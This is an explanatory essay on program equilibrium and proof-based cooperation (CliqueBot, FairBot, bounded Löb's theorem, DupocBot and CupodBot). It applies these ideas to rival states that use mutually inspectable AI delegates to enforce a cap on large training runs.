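# AI delegates with mutually inspectable code as commitment devices for states

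## What problem between states would an inspectable AI delegate solve?

An AI delegate is an AI agent that a state authorises to take a defined class of decisions on its behalf. It is inspectable if a rival state may examine its decision procedure before relying on it. Suppose two states agree to limit large AI training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and each gives a delegate the power to authorise or refuse every run within its borders. Each state then lets the other inspect its delegate. If both can see that each delegate will refuse runs above the agreed limit as long as the other does too, neither government has to rely on the other's promise. Game theorists study a simplified version of this arrangement, in which players submit computer programs that can read one another. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*,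 suggests that this version may help in understanding how advanced AI systems will deal with each other.

Long before AI, states had trouble making credible commitments, which are pledges about future action that the other side has good reason to believe. States often cannot make them because no court or police force above them can enforce what they sign.

### Why informed, rational states fail to agree

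War is the best-studied case. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war over a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon shows that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, which raises the question of why rational governments ever fight.

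James Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. The first is that states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do and have reasons to bluff, so they may misjudge what the other side will accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which both states would gain from an agreement, but at least one would later profit by breaking it, and the other expects this. Inspectable delegates are mainly meant to address commitment problems, which persist even when each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims.

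Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff to hold them to a truce, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot, however well they understand each other.

Fearon thinks the more common case among states is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a version in which fighting destroys part of the prize. As a simple illustration, suppose the territory yields 100 a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. The rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance from next year on.

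If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year, and the rising state can expect 32. Both would do better with a permanent split of 50 each. But from next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year from a war, so it will no longer accept 50, leaving the declining state with 36. Even if the rising state gave up the whole territory for the first year, that would not make up for many later years at 36 instead of 48. So the declining state attacks now, and both lose the even split they would have preferred.

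In general, let Δ be the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what it gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what fighting costs. With d at 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell shows that a large and rapid shift in power also underlies the gunslingers' problem, because whoever holds fire gives the other the advantage of surprise.

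It also explains some quarrels over sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed. A large training run may resemble those islands if the model it produces would strengthen its owner in the next round of bargaining.

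Fearon treats the commitment problem as only one cause of war in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia had no believable way to promise restraint in the Balkans. He concludes that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. This is a gap in the theory's explanation of war, but it does not affect the part that matters for delegates, the explanation of why a rival may refuse to believe in a peaceful bargain.

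### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The theory of programs that read one another mostly uses a simpler model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and credits the name and the story about prisoners to Albert Tucker. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses, and with the training cap as the thing to keep or break, the game looks like this (State A's payoff comes first):

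| | State B keeps the cap | State B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State A breaks the cap | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B keeps the cap, State A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If State B breaks the cap, State A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking the cap gives State A more in either case, so game theorists say that breaking it strictly dominates keeping it. The same holds for State B, so both break the cap and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

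Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting while the other cooperates.

Trust does not solve this problem, because State A does better by breaking the cap even if it is certain that State B will comply. An unconditional promise from State B, however credible, would only make State A more certain of receiving 5 for breaking the cap. Conditional cooperation would change State A's reasoning. If State B keeps the cap only when State A is shown to keep it, State A must choose between a payoff of 3 for keeping the cap and 1 for breaking it. A program that reads its counterpart's code before acting could in principle make such a conditional pledge.

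Real arms races fit the table only roughly. Clifton notes that scholars have long modelled them as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but also that states hold private information, negotiate over long periods and watch each other to some extent. None of these features appears in a game played once, in which neither player sees the other's choice before moving.

### How states make promises believable now

States usually expect to meet again, and this alone can support cooperation. Suppose each state keeps the cap until it detects a violation and then breaks it for good, and suppose each values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff this year. A violation that stays hidden for k years yields 5 a year until it is detected and 1 a year afterwards, while compliance yields 3 a year. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when δ^k is at least one half. If δ is 0.9, a state gains nothing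 from a violation that stays hidden for six years, but it gains from one that stays hidden for seven.

Axelrod argues that arms control can be stable only if each side detects violations soon enough for its response to remove the incentive to cheat. States have accepted some intrusion to detect violations sooner. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, for example, members let each other fly over their territory to observe military activities. Axelrod adds that the players must not know which encounter will be the last. If they do, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Repetition doesn't help the gunslingers because, as Fearon points out, a victim that one betrayal can eliminate has no later round in which to retaliate.

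Governments also try to make breaking their word more damaging to themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) surveys these methods as ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A leader can make a promise in public, so that voters and foreign governments will punish a breach, which political scientists call an audience cost. A record of restraint also helps, because it is evidence of the state's character and something the state would lose by breaking its word. A government can also pay a sunk cost, an expense it bears now whatever it does later. The classic example is mobilising troops in a crisis, which costs money immediately and so gives an opponent some evidence of the government's resolve, though it is not purely a sunk cost because it also changes the odds of a war.

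### What changes when power or leaders change

All of these methods depend on the future resembling the present, and Patell and Guest describe two ways in which it may not.

The power shift problem is that a commitment has to hold even after the state that made it becomes much stronger, when penalties that look large today may look trivial. In the table above, an audience cost of 3 cuts the reward for breaking the cap from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 a state gets by complying. If a new AI capability raises that reward to 50, the same audience cost no longer deters the state. The penalty may also shrink. Domestic voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still needs to deal with them.

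Sunk costs are an even weaker signal of restraint here. An aggressive state that expects to become dominant has good reason to pay them, pose as restrained and wait, because it has more to gain than a restrained state from avoiding an attack in the meantime. Once it is strong, the money it has already spent does not affect what it wants to do next.

The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is the set of its characteristics that others cannot observe, here how far it would want to exploit an overwhelming advantage. The standard models hold that type fixed, but real governments lose elections, replace their officials and change their minds, possibly because power has changed them. A signal that proves the current leaders sincere is weak evidence about their successors. This problem adds to the one Fearon and Powell describe, since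 the states' motives never change in their models of preventive war.

Reassurance may still be possible despite both problems. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that an overwhelming AI advantage is possible, or that the United States will obtain one. Such a rival may need only enough reassurance to refrain from a preventive attack. A commitment may also need to last only until the rival catches up. In the hardest case, where the advantage is certain, they think credible restraint would require both technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy effort.

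One of the more speculative ways to make a state's commitment credible is to remove its option of breaking it, for instance by building AI systems that would refuse to help even if their operators asked. An inspectable delegate is a similar idea. It is attractive because a fixed decision procedure gives the same answers after its state has grown stronger or changed its government. That helps only while the state leaves the procedure in place and continues to obey it, and a rival's ability to check either condition depends partly on what kind of software the delegate is.

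### Code, weights and retraining

People write the rule that a hand-written program follows. A delegate for the training cap might compare the size of a proposed run with the agreed limit and return "refuse" if the run is larger. Anyone who knows the programming language can follow these steps for any input, although a long program takes work. But reading the code doesn't show whether its output determines what is actually done. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each may know the other's program perfectly and still lack proof that the program controls which button the other robot presses.

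The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules line by line. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's response to an input depends on its weights, which number in the billions in large models. Training sets these weights by running the network on examples or tasks, scoring the results, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeating this many times. A network trained to enforce the cap might refuse every oversized run in every test, yet contain no line of text that states the rule. A rival with a full copy of the weights can run the network on as many cases as it likes, but predicting its behavior in an untested case is much harder.

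In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä observes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed advanced systems could check each other's source code, and that the rise of large learned systems has made this assumption look weaker. Even full access to a system's structure does not guarantee understanding it. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but after years of work they still mostly do not understand its nervous system.

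Weights are also easy to change. Retraining alters a network's weights through further training, and so may alter its behaviour. Fine-tuning is an inexpensive form of retraining that adds a comparatively small amount of training to a finished network. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can, at little expense, undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. A state would therefore have to show that its delegate had the right disposition on the day of the inspection and that nobody had changed it since. Patell and Guest also worry that a system that would itself keep a commitment might help to build a later one that would not.

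A government can edit hand-written code just as quickly, but an inspector who compares two versions of a short program can see which rule has changed. With two sets of weights, the inspector can see that the numbers differ but may not be able to tell whether the new network still refuses the runs that the old one refused.

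## How can two programs that read each other's code cooperate?

The theory starts with delegates that are much simpler than neural networks, namely short programs that another program can read in full. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text and outputs a move in an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players then get that game's payoffs for those moves.

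Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a recent formal definition. Let run(p‖q) be the move that program p outputs after reading program q. If State A submits p and State B submits q, State A's payoff is

U_A(p, q) = u_A(run(p‖q), run(q‖p)),

where u_A is State A's payoff in the ordinary game. State B's payoff U_B has the same form. A pair of programs (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

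U_A(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_A(p, q\*) for every permitted program p, and

U_B(p\*, q\*) ≥ U_B(p\*, q) for every permitted program q.

In words, neither state could have earned more by submitting a different program, given what the other submitted. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves. The difference matters because p appears twice in State A's payoff, once as the program that determines State A's move and once as the text that State B's program reads. By changing its program, State A may therefore change what State B does, which it could not do in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

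### A program that recognises its own copy

The obvious rule, to keep the cap if and only if the other side keeps it, does not always determine a move. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that if both players promise to match each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome fits. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if the other program does the same, neither ever finishes, as Howard (1988) observed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

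Howard's solution was to make the move depend on the other program's text. His program cooperates if that text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. As his paper was about to go to print, he learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard called the strategy MIRROR. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, renamed it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. A delegate for the training cap could follow the same rule:

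*If the other delegate's text is identical to mine, refuse runs above the limit. Otherwise, authorise them.*

Such a program can compare another program's text with its own without containing a complete copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard does this by storing only half of the program and using that half twice. The program consists of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. When it reads another program, it checks that the first part matches the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in the programming language BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a line that marks the end.

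He also imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. Each program gets 2 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. Five entrants always defect and five use MIRROR. Each program that always defects scores 9, one point from each of its nine opponents. Each MIRROR program scores 13, because it gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors.

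### Why no replacement program earns more

Suppose State B has submitted the exact-copy program. With the payoffs used earlier for the training cap, State A faces these possibilities:

| State A submits | State B's program | State A's program | State A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | keeps the cap | keeps the cap | 3 |
| A different program that breaks the cap | breaks the cap | breaks the cap | 1 |
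| A different program that keeps the cap | breaks the cap | keeps the cap | 0 |

State A cannot earn the payoff of 5, because its program would have to break the cap while State B's program keeps it. State B's program keeps the cap only when it reads an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy would keep the cap too. Any other program earns State A at most 1, so State A does best by submitting the copy. The same reasoning applies to State B.

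Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If State B submits a program that breaks the cap whatever it reads, no program earns State A more than 1. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The exact-copy program is at least safe to submit. It never keeps the cap while the other side breaks it, so its owner gets 1 or more whatever the rival submits.

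### The folk theorem

Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Constraints in Games*, treated submitting programs as a game in its own right and extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. He calls an outcome enforceable if each player has a punishing move that keeps the other from doing better than in that outcome. He notes that any enforceable outcome can be an equilibrium when the players choose programs.

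The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He covered games with any number of players and let programs randomise their moves. His main result is similar to the folk theorem for repeated games and is also called a folk theorem.

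The theorem depends on each player's threat point, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. For State A this is

v_A = min over State B's strategies of (max over State A's replies of u_A).

Suppose State B keeps the cap with probability q. State A's best reply is to break the cap, which earns it 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average. State B minimises this by setting q to 0, so State A's threat point, v_A, is 1. State A can also guarantee itself 1 by breaking the cap, whatever State B does. In a two-player game with randomised strategies, a player's threat point always equals the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself without knowing the other player's strategy.

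Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least its threat point. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) spell out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that "feasible" here means the players can produce the payoffs on average while each randomises independently. In the cap example, 3 each and 1 each both qualify. So does 2.25 each, the average if each state keeps the cap with probability one half, and so do some very unequal payoffs. An outcome in which State A always keeps the cap and State B always breaks it does not qualify, because State A would get 0, which is below its threat point.

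To support a chosen outcome, all the players submit the same program. It lists each player's part in the agreement and the strategies the others can use to hold that player to its threat point. The program compares the other programs' text with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreement. Otherwise, it carries out its share of the punishment for the player whose program differs. Each copy is told which player it represents, so identical programs can still make different moves.

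A player that submits a different program therefore gets no more than its threat point, which is no more than it would get under the agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is defection, so the "otherwise" line of the exact-copy program is already a punishment clause, and it cuts a deviating state's payoff from 3 to at most 1. No equilibrium can give a state less than 1, because the state could get at least that much by submitting a program that always breaks the cap.

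When states meet repeatedly, the same threat takes effect only after the rival detects a violation. In a program game, the punishing program reads the deviator's code before anyone moves, so the deviator never gets the payoff of 5. The result therefore holds even if the states meet only once.

### Devices that are not software

The same argument applies outside computing. Kalai and colleagues define a commitment device as anything that selects its owner's move based on which device the other player has chosen. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, but a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer or comes without one faces an aggressive opponent.

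Their other examples include price advertisements and legal contracts. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to institutions that can read each other's rules, such as companies with published bylaws. Duclaux and colleagues add governmental constitutions and the weights of AI models. Two states could thus each write the training cap into law, with a clause that suspends the cap unless the other state's law contains the same clause. Officials and courts would still have to apply that clause, a task that a software delegate is supposed to take over.

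Kalai and colleagues also keep commitment voluntary. Each player may choose a move directly instead of using a conditional device, and the other player's device cannot respond to that move. Even so, their result for two players covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's, because their players can coordinate their random choices.

Suppose two states claim a prize worth 10 that they cannot divide. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both insist, they quarrel and end up with 2 each. If both give way, neither gets anything. When each insists independently with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3.125, when p = 5/8. If they tossed a fair coin for the prize instead, each would expect 5.

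The devices can carry out that toss without a referee. Each state attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to its device. The devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and give the prize to State A if the result is below one half and to State B otherwise. As long as one state picks its number at random, the other cannot change the odds. If a state's device does not specify the same lottery, the other state's device insists, which leaves the first state with at most 2.

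### What the theorem assumes

Each program must receive the other's exact and complete text. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since outsiders can often query an AI model without seeing its weights. If State B's delegate cannot see a change in State A's delegate, it cannot respond, and State A can again raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Economists have disagreed about whether delegation can affect a game when the other players cannot observe it. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that unobserved delegation cannot really change a game's equilibrium, and a 1993 reply by Fershtman and Kalai that it can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

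The assumption remains when delegates are described by numbers instead of text. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), Todorov, ten Napel and Müller let each player choose a number θ. A player's probability of cooperating rises with the sum of its own θ and γ times the other player's θ, so γ measures how strongly each responds to the other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own θ in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

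With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula puts the tipping point at γ = 3/7. When both states are equally likely to keep or break the cap, a small rise in State A's probability of keeping it lowers State A's expected payoff by 1.5 times that rise. An equal rise in State B's probability raises State A's expected payoff by 3.5 times the rise. State A therefore gains by moving towards cooperation once State B's response is more than 3/7 as strong as State A's own change. This result applies only to the first steps from that midpoint, and each side still has full access to the other's parameters. When Todorov and colleagues also had the players learn the strength of the response, starting from zero, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate.

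Each player must also submit without seeing the other's submission. In the lottery, if State A saw State B's number first, it could choose a number that guaranteed it the prize. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes for a contract that works like a coin toss. Each side could instead publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes and reveal the factors later. Until then, its rival cannot in practice work out whether there are two or three.

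Every program has to finish and produce a move. Comparing two texts always ends, but more elaborate programs may run forever, and Rubinstein shows that no program can predict, for every opponent, whether that opponent will halt when reading it. To ensure that programs halt, Howard imposes a time limit and Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) instead lets a program that never halts count as defecting. That would be a natural rule for the cap, though a crashed delegate would then have the same effect as a hostile one.

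Finally, nobody may change a program after submitting it. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews ways for AI agents to make commitments, lists modification after inspection as one difficulty for program equilibrium. If State A could show State B's delegate an exact copy and then run a program that breaks the cap, it would get the 5 that the theorem rules out. The theorem also assumes that the state does what its program outputs, and Clifton's two robots illustrate the gap between the two.

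### One changed character

Even if all these assumptions hold, the exact-copy program is hard to use. Howard noted that anyone could add a few spaces to one line of his program, make the same change in the stored copy, and get a program that recognises its own copies but not his. The two versions would defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria "extremely fragile", and Barasz and colleagues compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

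Agreeing on a text at the outset may be easier for states than keeping two working delegates identical for years. Kalai and colleagues observe that buyers and sellers face a similar problem, since a sale goes through only if both sign the same contract, and that they usually solve it by talking beforehand. Treaty negotiators already settle on common wording. But if one state corrected a bug on Monday and the other made the same correction on Tuesday, both delegates would authorise oversized runs while their code differed.

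The delegates could carry a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then decide in advance which programs belong on it. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that chooses the move and letting the rest differ. An inspector would then have to check that nothing else in the program could override that part. Howard also described pairs of different programs that recognise each other. These would let two states use different software, but each program would still have to match the text the other expects exactly.

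A delegate that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will refuse to cooperate if someone corrects a spelling mistake in its counterpart's comments (notes for human readers), just as it would if someone added a rule that breaks the cap. Neural networks make the problem worse, because two networks trained separately will almost never have identical weights, even if they behave alike. Later researchers have therefore designed programs that try to prove or simulate what the other program will do.

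## Can differently written programs still recognise each other as cooperative?

To cooperate with a rival's differently written code, a delegate has to judge the other program by what it does, not how it is written. It can search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, or run that program and look at the result.

### Cooperation through proof

Barasz and colleagues call the basic proof-searching program FairBot. As a delegate for the training cap, it would follow this rule:

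*If I can prove that the other delegate will refuse runs above the limit when it faces me, refuse them too. Otherwise, authorise them.*

FairBot searches for its proof in Peano arithmetic, a formal system built on the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A formal system has fixed axioms and rules of inference, so a computer can check each line of a proof. Peano arithmetic is strong enough for proving things about software because a number can encode a program's text, and statements about what the program does then become statements about that number.

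If the other delegate refuses every oversized run whatever it reads, there is a short proof of this, and FairBot refuses them too. If the other delegate always authorises them, no proof of refusal exists, and FairBot also authorises them. Two FairBots are a harder case because each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit the rule, as they do when two players merely promise to match each other.

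In fact two FairBots always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, and it follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Peano arithmetic can express this statement about itself, since a proof is also a text that can stand for a number. Löb's theorem is then:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.

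The arrow means "if … then". Peano arithmetic cannot prove this condition for every φ, although one would expect anything provable to be true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers the case where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

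The condition does hold for statements that would become true if someone proved them, and cooperation between FairBots is one of these. Let *a* be the statement "State A's delegate keeps the cap" and *b* the statement "State B's delegate keeps the cap". The proof has five steps:

1. State A's delegate keeps the cap if *b* has a proof, so □*b* → *a*.
2. State B's delegate keeps the cap if *a* has a proof, so □*a* → *b*.
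3. Anyone with a proof of "*a* and *b*" can extract a proof of each, so □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*).
4. Together these give □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "*a* and *b*".

Peano arithmetic can prove the first four lines using only the text of the two programs. The fifth line is the statement that a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will keep the cap, so it keeps the cap too.

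This may feel like a trick, because it doesn't show where the apparent regress stops. Critch and colleagues explain the proof of Löb's theorem for a case like this one. It uses a sentence that refers to itself:

Ψ: *If this sentence has a proof, both delegates keep the cap.*

Ψ is the statement that if Ψ has a proof, both delegates keep the cap. Suppose Ψ has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so it is also provable that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both delegates keep the cap, and delegates that have such a proof do keep it. So if Ψ has a proof, both delegates keep the cap, which proves Ψ. Ψ therefore has a proof, and both delegates keep the cap. Neither delegate has to follow an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

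FairBot never keeps the cap while the other side breaks it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that faces FairBot gets 3 if its own delegate provably keeps the cap and at most 1 if it does not. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, and correcting a spelling mistake in one delegate's code no longer destroys it. The delegates can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different axioms, provided that both can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

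FairBot also keeps the cap when it faces a delegate that would keep it unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, because breaking the cap would have earned its owner 5 instead of 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other delegate would break the cap against a delegate that always breaks it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but breaks the cap against delegates that always keep it. A government would probably not want this in an arms control agreement, because its delegate would respond to a rival's unilateral restraint by authorising larger runs.

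The extra condition also makes the logic harder. To show that FairBot would break the cap against a persistent violator, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot therefore makes this one check in a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

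### Proofs of limited length

A search through all possible proofs may never end, so no real delegate could follow FairBot's rule as it stands. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; journal version 2019) limits the search to proofs of up to k characters. The program breaks the cap if it finds no such proof that the other side will keep it. This bounded program is now usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", keeps the cap unless it can prove within k characters that the other side will break it.

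The limit on proof length can determine whether a program cooperates. Critch and colleagues consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect, against a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates because no proof of the other's defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds one and defects.

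The proof that DupocBot cooperates with its own copy uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with budget k. Suppose the formal system can prove, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. The theorem says that p(k) then has such a proof for every k above some threshold. The condition holds when p(k) is the statement "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy", because DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof of this within its budget. Two copies with a large enough budget therefore cooperate.

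Few people expect the two programs to cooperate. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them reached the right answer by a valid argument on their first attempt. In later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

The same theorem shows that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. This happens even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. A proof of mutual defection is self-fulfilling for CupodBot, just as a proof of mutual cooperation is for DupocBot. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal how they work should consider first switching from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's. For the training cap, this would mean replacing "comply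 unless we can show that they will cheat" with "comply only once we can show that they will comply".

Other reasonable-sounding rules also behave unexpectedly. Critch and colleagues show that a delegate can safely use the rule "keep the cap if I can prove that, if I keep it, the other side will too". With large budgets, such delegates cooperate with each other and with DupocBot. They also consider a defensive rule, "break the cap if I can prove that, if I keep it, the other side will break it". They expected a delegate with this rule to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator.

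As a safeguard, a government lawyer might well draft a rule telling a delegate to break the cap if it can prove that "if the delegate keeps the cap, the other side will break it". Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget for searching for proofs, a delegate following this rule defects against everyone. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. A proof that the delegate will break the cap therefore also proves the rule's condition, and would lead the delegate to break the cap whatever the other side does.

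Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a way to close it. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. By September, one version had a computer-checked proof, for a purpose-built set of proof rules. In November, Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for Peano arithmetic with one added axiom, and proved that DupocBot cooperates with its own copy. They also proved an assumption of earlier work, that the system can verify its own proofs without an unacceptable increase in length.

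Nobody has worked out how large the budget must be. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking for an explicit number above which two copies cooperate and asking whether that number grows only moderately with program length. The November proof shows that a threshold exists but doesn't compute it. A state choosing its delegate's budget today would have no formula for checking whether it was large enough. If it was too small, both delegates would find no proof and authorise oversized runs, even though each was ready to cooperate.

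### DupocBot against CupodBot

Suppose one state adopts the cautious rule, DupocBot, and the other adopts the trusting one, CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. The proof was difficult because both programs use the same proof checker, which may not treat the two words alike.

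Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by choosing a formal system that treats the two moves symmetrically. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect. These statements are mirror images, so with equal budgets both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, whatever the budget, and each program takes its default action, with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating.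 In the cap example, the state using CupodBot gets 0 and the state using DupocBot gets 5.

Duclaux and colleagues checked this result, and the rest of their theory, in Lean, a programming language whose core software verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. Readers don't have to trust those agents, because Lean rejects any invalid step, but they do have to check that the ten definitions that all the results depend on express the intended concepts. The same approach could help rival states, since each could verify a proof about a delegate without trusting whoever produced it.

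### Results that depend on the length of proofs

The Lean work covers 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program paired with itself. It settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

The problem arises when one program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed. Another program with the same limit on proof length may be unable to confirm that failure, because proving it can take more characters than the limit allows. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one and defect if it does not. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. It therefore defects, but any proof that it defects is longer than its limit.

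One of the nine undecided pairings sets DupocBot against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. This program first searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove, within its own budget, that this search fails. Otherwise it defects, even though the other program cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues trace all nine cases to what they call the bounded consistency problem. For any number n, their system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that such a proof needs at least some positive power of n symbols, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If any of the undecided searches succeeded within its budget, about n symbols would be enough.

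The open problem also affects PrudentBot, which is not among the 12 programs. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version with a limited budget exists. Whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot depends on whether the budget is large enough for a proof that a search failed. DupocBot's cooperation with itself, CupodBot's defection against itself and the result for DupocBot against CupodBot do not depend on the open problem.

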